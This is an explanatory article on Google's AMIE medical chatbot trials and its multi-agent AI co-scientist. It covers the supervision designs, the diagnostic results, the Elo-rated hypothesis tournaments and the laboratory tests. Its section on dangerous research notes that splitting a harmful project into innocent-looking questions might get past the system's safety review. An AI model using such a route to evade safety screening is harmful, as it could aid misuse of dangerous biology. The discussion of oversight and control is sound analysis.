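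1. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, a patient describes the problem to AMIE by text chat.
2. A physician watches the chat live through screen sharing. The physician must stop it if someone seems in immediate danger, if AMIE causes serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asks to stop.
3. AMIE suggests possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The supervising physician then talks to the patient and corrects any mistakes.
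4. The clinician who will see the patient receives the transcript and a summary.
5. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors read the patient's records to determine the final diagnosis.

Of 114 patients who enrolled, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), citing the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors noted one made-up statement and corrected or added to as many as six chats. The March version counted only three such cases. In one, AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. In the other two, the supervisor asked further questions to rule out an emergency and clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. These additions seem more important than the wrong date, because without a supervisor the patient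 might not have received them.

The absence of safety stops is encouraging but does not establish a very low risk. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients. None of them went on to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognizes an emergency and sends the patient to hospital, which may be its most important task for someone with no doctor.

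Clinicians mostly liked the summaries. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the material. In 33 of the other 44, they found it helpful for preparing, and in one they found it somewhat harmful. Some said in interviews that they could spend the visit checking facts instead of collecting them. Google announced the *Lancet* paper in a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The title slightly overstates the evidence for better relationships, which consists mainly of what participants said, with no ordinary visits for comparison. Fewer than half of patients thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, although their attitudes to AI in general improved after the chat.

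AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases and included it among its top seven in 90%. But in 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. It was often the judgment of a clinician to whom the researchers had sent AMIE's list, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence. AMIE's accuracy stayed high in the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis, which is better evidence.

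Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of treatment plans, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE no longer had the large lead it had shown in the simulated text chats. The clinicians could now examine patients and read their records, and most also had AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. These conditions favored the clinicians but were also much closer to how they work.

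Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it made visits safer, shorter or more accurate. Results from one academic hospital in Boston are also weak evidence about a rural clinic with fewer staff and different diseases. A physician watched every chat and corrected mistakes afterward, so the study measured the safety of AMIE with a supervisor. Patients knew that someone was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Natarajan first wanted to know whether a supervised trial could proceed safely. The study answers that question fairly well, but it does not show that patients could rely on AMIE alone.

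The study also showed a problem with comparing AI systems to drugs. After 50 chats, AMIE had become slow, so the team replaced its base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. A drug company would not change the compound halfway through a trial. If every new model needs a new series of trials, the evidence will always come from an old system. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much a system can change before the old results stop applying.

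Most of the program remains at an earlier stage. Liévin and colleagues studied treatment over several visits in simulation, the video studies were also simulated, and the cardiology trial used completed records. In March 2026, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam wrote that larger studies with controlled comparisons were still to come.

### Oversight that could reach more patients

A physician who watches every chat spends more time than AMIE saves. Such supervision is acceptable in a safety trial but could never work for billions of people.

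The team has tested a version called g-AMIE that needs less of a doctor's time. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes a procedure in which g-AMIE interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It then prepares a summary, a differential diagnosis, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews and edits these at a convenient time in a web interface called the "clinician cockpit". Brodeur and colleagues report that in a simulated OSCE, g-AMIE gave the overseeing physician better material than nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other primary care physicians did.

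This arrangement is much more practical, but the patients were again actors. It also depends on how carefully the physician reads, as the "basilar ganglia" error showed. In Boston, over a quarter of the returned surveys came from clinicians who had not read AMIE's material before the visit, partly because research staff had to prepare and email it by hand.

In 2024, Natarajan proposed a model that can detect when it is unsure, an ability he called a missing piece of the puzzle. When unsure, it would say so to the patient, withhold its advice and ask an expert for help. If it could safely handle 90 of every 100 patients and refer the other ten to a doctor, one doctor could cover ten times as many people.

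The saving is safe only if the ten cases include those the model would get wrong, and the Boston results cast doubt on that. The researchers examined the probabilities AMIE gave to its possible diagnoses during each chat. Its confidence rose as the conversation went on but was unrelated to whether it was right. A rule that passed on only the low-confidence cases would therefore have missed many wrong diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues note that doctors' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. Comparing several independent answers, as Med-Gemini does, might work better, but the study did not test that.

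### Triadic care and the doctor in every pocket

The team's current plan for deployment is triadic care, which involves the patient, the AI and a doctor, with the doctor in charge. The Boston study was a limited example. AMIE took the history and suggested diagnoses, then the clinician examined the patient and chose the treatment. This plan makes good sense in a busy clinic, but it fits less well with Natarajan's 2023 aim of putting a general practitioner in the pocket of billions, because many of the people he had in mind have no doctor.

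Remote sign-off could bring the two closer. If it cut a doctor's time per patient from ten minutes to two, the saving Natarajan once expected from AI-drafted replies, the doctor could serve about five times as many patients, including some who live far away. But someone would still have to examine the patients, run tests and supply medicine.

Triadic care is also in tension with the program's more ambitious language. In the 2024 interview, Natarajan called the team's primary mission "medical superintelligence" that could democratize access to healthcare. If a system became much better than doctors, giving doctors the final word could sometimes make care worse, so triadic care is easiest to defend while the system's reliability remains unproven.

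The need for doctors to oversee AI may be temporary. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually assess patients and make decisions by itself in certain situations, with doctors monitoring it instead of approving each step. They want further safety studies first, including studies of patients nobody has screened in advance. Natarajan co-led that paper, but in his June 2026 talk he still insisted that AI's role was to augment doctors. He seems to want doctors in charge for now without ruling out more independence for AI later. He has not specified what evidence would justify the change.

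### AI risk and better models

Natarajan is more relaxed about AI risk in general than about releasing a medical product. He said in 2024 that every powerful technology is dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or harm, and gave fire, steam engines, electricity and nuclear energy as examples. He said society had eventually found ways to benefit from each, and he expected the same with AI after a lot of debate. That history offers only limited reassurance, because people learned to manage steam and electricity partly through accidents. Natarajan's staged trials are meant to avoid learning about medical AI that way.

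Labenz wanted rapid adoption of existing models but a pause in scaling, which means training ever larger models with more computing power. He feared that a few more rounds could produce something truly superhuman. He asked whether the team could still build its AI doctor if Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models in 2024, were the best it would ever have. Natarajan thought it could, but said it would take longer than with better models. His example was Waymo, whose driverless cars work without human-level general intelligence because the company spent years on simulation, safety and rare situations. Saab was less certain. He thought fixing hallucinations and basic reasoning errors would require better models, though not necessarily larger ones. Natarajan did not say whether he supported a pause.

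Better models seem to have helped since then. The Boston version of AMIE used Gemini 2.5 with no medical fine-tuning, whereas the original needed repeated rounds of self-play. But a better model does little to shorten the rest of the process. The Boston team took about seven months to complete 100 chats, and had to wait eight weeks after each appointment to find out what was wrong with the patient.

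## How did the medical work lead to an AI co-scientist, and do its ideas hold up?

In 2023, Natarajan and his colleague Tao Tu gave a talk on Med-PaLM at Stanford. Gary Peltz, a geneticist there, asked them afterwards whether such a system could generate scientific hypotheses as well as answer questions. Many of Natarajan's colleagues were skeptical, according to *After seeing Parkinson's take his father, this Googler found a new mission*, and hallucinations were still a serious concern, but a small group went ahead with the idea.

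Peltz was interested in the unknown causes of rare diseases, so the early work was a search for genes. *Genetic Diagnosis and Discovery Enabled by Large Language Models* describes how researchers gave Med-PaLM 2 lists of candidate genes from earlier studies of six traits in mice. It picked the gene that experiments had already confirmed, though its training data may have included some of those experiments. The researchers then turned to a problem that had not been fully explained: 16 of 80 inbred mouse strains lose their hearing by the age of three months. A variant of *Cdh23* explains part of this, but other genes had to be involved. Med-PaLM 2 suggested another gene, and collaborators at Stanford tested the suggestion by disabling that gene in mice. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that the data were very promising.

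In the same interview, he argued that "the flip side of hallucinations is creativity", and that science needs creativity. A model that only repeated what it had read could never propose anything new. The argument is plausible, but the usefulness of the model's guesses depends on how well someone can sort the good ones from the bad. A false statement can harm a patient immediately, whereas a scientist can test a hypothesis before relying on it. But testing is expensive, and a bad hypothesis can waste months of work.

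### How the AI co-scientist works

The AI co-scientist is meant to do much of the sorting before a scientist sees the results. In a June 2026 talk reported by Air Street Press, Natarajan said chatbots mostly give quick answers based on surface patterns, while discovery takes slow, deliberate thought. He drew on the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go through self-play and search. The AI co-scientist uses self-play to debate hypotheses, as AMIE had used it to practice consultations.

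Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of agents that all run on Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. Natarajan is the last-listed author of the paper, which *Nature* published in May 2026. A run goes as follows:

1. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints. A Supervisor agent turns it into a plan and assigns work to the other agents.
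2. The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates among experts.
3. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It discards obviously flawed ideas, searches for earlier work on the rest, and breaks each one into assumptions that it checks separately.
4. The Ranking agent holds a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs. A Proximity agent groups similar ideas, so that close rivals are more likely to meet.
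5. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. It never overwrites the originals, and its new versions must compete too.
6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates, and adds its advice to the other agents' instructions for the next round.
7. At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list and an overview of possible experiments.

Unlike AMIE's early training, this process doesn't change the model's parameters. The system improves during a run only because its instructions get longer and include more relevant information. Gottweis and colleagues illustrate this with a search for drugs against ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. If 90% of the reviews include the criticism that a proposed drug cannot pass from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent can add a check for this problem to the reviewer's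 instructions for every later review.

The scientist can add ideas or criticism along the way. In the leukemia study described below, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing among the results.

### What an Elo rating measures

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. If its rating is A and its opponent's is B, its expected score in a match is:

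E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

The result is between 0 and 1 and can be read as the chance of winning. After the match, the new rating is A + K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose a new ALS hypothesis rated 1,200 meets one rated 1,400. With a 200-point difference, the new hypothesis has an expected score of E = 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. The debate reveals that the drug in the higher-rated hypothesis cannot reach the brain, and the new hypothesis wins. With K at 32, a common value in chess, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the higher-rated one loses the same number. If the new hypothesis had lost, as expected, it would have dropped only about 8 points, so an upset moves the ratings more than a predictable result does.

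The rules of chess determine who won a game, but here a Gemini model picks the winner after a debate between hypotheses that Gemini also wrote. If the model has learned something false about biology, it may propose a hypothesis based on that error and then rate it highly. The ratings are also relative, so one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are false. A high rating is therefore useful for deciding which ideas to read first, but it is not evidence that an idea is true.

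This matters because the paper's main computer evaluation uses the system's own ratings. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run were rated considerably higher than early ones. On 15 goals written by biomedical experts, the AI co-scientist's hypotheses also came to be rated higher than the experts' own best guesses and the answers of several other models.

Gottweis and colleagues tested how well the reviewer could separate correct answers from incorrect ones on GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions. With web search, it scored 0.651 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The run used Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a current model would probably do better, but the reviewer was clearly fallible. Search helped much more with judging novelty, lowering the reviewer's average novelty score for already published ideas from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

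Human experts only slightly preferred the AI co-scientist's output. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system produced which. The AI co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5.

### Leukemia drugs in cell lines

The team worked with outside scientists to test some of the ideas in the laboratory. When Labenz introduced this work in The Cognitive Revolution's *New in Nature* (2025), he said the system had run in fully autonomous mode. But according to the *Nature* paper, experts guided the system in all three projects and chose which of its ideas to test.

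One project used the AI co-scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed the system's 30 top-ranked candidates from a pool of 2,300 approved drugs and picked five for laboratory tests on leukemia cells. Three of the five reduced the cells' survival. Judging that rate would require knowing how often drugs succeed when oncologists choose them without the system.

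The melanoma drug binimetinib, the most potent of the three, also shows that success in a cell test may not carry over to patients. An earlier clinical trial had found that it did little by itself for heavily treated patients whose leukemia had returned or resisted treatment. The AI co-scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. But when the team later asked for a more detailed clinical analysis, the system recommended binimetinib for frail, heavily treated patients, because it should interact less with their antifungal drugs. Gottweis and colleagues present this recommendation as a success, although these patients are much like those in the disappointing trial.

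The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three from the list, and one, KIRA6, had a substantial effect. The table gives the nanomolar concentration needed for half the maximum effect, so a lower number means a more potent drug.

| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
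| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6, which suggests that a dose could kill this kind of leukemia cell and spare non-leukemia cells. But KIRA6 was more potent against the non-leukemia cells than against two of the four leukemia lines. KIRA6 might suit one subtype of the disease, but confirming that would take much more testing. The idea was also only moderately new, as the system's own review noted, because other researchers had already studied KIRA6's target protein in this leukemia.

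Seven drug combinations also gave mixed results. The drugs mostly strengthened each other in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some strengthened each other and some interfered with each other.

### Liver scarring in organoids

Peltz's own laboratory ran the test on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The AI co-scientist looked for proteins that control which genes are active and that might drive the scarring. Experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses, and the laboratory tested drugs aimed at the three proposed targets on organoids, tiny liver models grown from human cells. Drugs for two of the targets significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells.

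One was vorinostat, which US regulators have already approved for a cancer. In his June 2026 talk, Natarajan said it had cut a form of damage to chromatin, the packaged DNA in a cell's nucleus, by more than 91%. The damage was caused by TGF-beta, a signaling protein that promotes scarring. The figure refers to chromatin damage, not scar tissue. Natarajan used the case to illustrate what he calls complementary intelligence, in which an AI system that draws on a wide range of research can suggest a cancer drug that a liver specialist might never think of, and the specialist can judge the suggestion.

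This is probably the most useful of the laboratory results, because the drug is available, its side effects are known, and fibrosis has few treatments. However, an organoid can't show whether patients would tolerate the drug for as long as they needed it. Gottweis and colleagues warn that even strong laboratory results don't guarantee that a drug will work in a living body. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how much different kinds of evidence can support, limits the claim from such tests to saying that candidates "received in vitro support in expert-guided settings", where in vitro means outside a living body.

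### The gene-transfer mechanism and the dispute over its novelty

A new hypothesis may take years to check, so the third project used a question the researchers had already answered. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying how genes, including some for antibiotic resistance, spread between bacteria. They studied carriers called cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that can build their own protein shell. To enter a new cell, the shell needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage tail usually attaches only to certain bacteria, so it was unclear how the same cf-PICIs had reached several species.

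The group had found, but not yet published, that the shells can attach to tails from many different phages, which gives them access to many hosts. After two days, the AI co-scientist returned the same mechanism as its top-ranked hypothesis. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, and Natarajan assured him that it had not. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reported the test in *Cell*, which also published the laboratory findings.

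The AI co-scientist had received a 2023 paper in which the group showed that these elements steal phage tails to spread. Early coverage made the result sound more mysterious than it was. The BBC report, as quoted on Slashdot, stressed that the hypothesis had not been published anywhere else, but this was true only of the complete hypothesis. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. The researchers had at first assumed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it could pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the hypothesis quickly because it did not apply the limit that had slowed the researchers.

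Penadés accepted that the pieces were already in print but said the system had been able to put them together. This is a fair defense, because combining scattered findings is a large part of research, and specialists had taken years to drop an assumption that the system either rejected or never made. But it supports a smaller claim than the discovery of something wholly new. The system also had help from people who knew the answer, since they chose the question and supplied the background. A scientist with an unsolved problem doesn't know which papers matter.

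The AI co-scientist also gave Penadés four other hypotheses. He told the BBC that all four made sense, and that his group had never considered one of them and was now investigating it. If experiments confirm that hypothesis, it will be better evidence of originality than the match.

Peltz, Penadés and Costa are co-authors of the *Nature* paper, so these tests were not independent of the project. *Scientific slop*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on genomics, still calls the examples preliminary. Wider access should make outside tests easier. A June 2026 Air Street Press profile reports that all 17 US Department of Energy national laboratories were getting access to Google DeepMind's science models, including the AI co-scientist.

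### Why biology came first

All three projects were in biology. Natarajan said in June 2026 that the system's basic design is not specific to biology, but that it had succeeded there because the field's huge unread literature contains useful connections. He considered chemistry harder for the system, and mathematics and physics harder still, because they reward following one line of reasoning very deeply. His remark applies to this system and not to AI in general. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the community behind Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

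Even in biology, the AI co-scientist is limited by its reliance on the literature. It uses mainly open-access papers and rarely has access to failed experiments, because scientists often don't publish them. A drug that several laboratories have tried without success may therefore look like an untested opportunity.

Two months after Natarajan's talk, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, described an extended version of the co-scientist that had made some progress outside biology. The system designed a safer way to make an MXene, a very thin layered material usually made with toxic chemicals. A semi-automated reactor produced something with a similar layered structure, though the researchers had not confirmed its atomic structure. According to TechFeed (2026), people led this work and gave the system 25 rounds of feedback.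 The system also adapted recipes for three ultrathin semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment, and all three grew on the first attempt.

In the computing project, the system independently devised a way of organizing a model's work on a question. This method outscored six leading models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Physicians who did not know the source of the answers also judged the method's answers less likely to cause harm.

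### Dangerous research and robotic laboratories

Knowledge of how resistance genes spread could help someone stop the spread or cause it on purpose. By default, the AI co-scientist therefore requires hypotheses to be safe, as well as plausible, novel, testable and aligned with the scientist's goal. The Reflection agent makes a preliminary judgment of safety and ethics in its first review, and can discard a hypothesis before it enters the tournament. This quick review does not use web search, so the model has to detect any danger from the text. Someone who divided a harmful project into innocent-looking questions might get past it.

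A human scientist still had to choose and run the experiments. In 2024, Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that the team was not trying to connect its system to a robotic laboratory because it did not yet know enough about how to control such a setup safely. He wanted an expert to approve or control the experiments, and expected the methods of control to improve. The drawback, according to Khaled Saab, was that each hypothesis took months to test. He hoped that better simulations of biology would shorten the wait.

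Google has since moved closer to what Natarajan ruled out. The *Nature* paper he co-authored describes a closed loop as a long-term possibility, with the system proposing experiments, laboratory machines running them and the results returning to the system. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced agents that already work in such loops to design molecules that bind to cancer targets. Natarajan is not listed as an author, but two of the three authors, Petar Sirkovic and Annalisa Pawlosky, also worked on the AI co-scientist.

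Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes one precaution, a framework called VERID. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each container and the supply of pipette tips. Before the robot receives an instruction, VERID checks for problems such as a collision or the wrong container. In one experiment, the agent identified a molecule as better for detecting the protein myoglobin, but a control test showed that the molecule did not really recognize its target. The agent then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

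The robot therefore caught an error that more debate between agents might have missed. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the procedures and supervise the robot. Natarajan asked in 2024 for an expert in the loop, and this arrangement keeps one, but the expert now approves a machine's work instead of doing the experiment. VERID's checks can prevent accidents at the bench, but the person reading the sequence still decides whether a molecule is safe to make.
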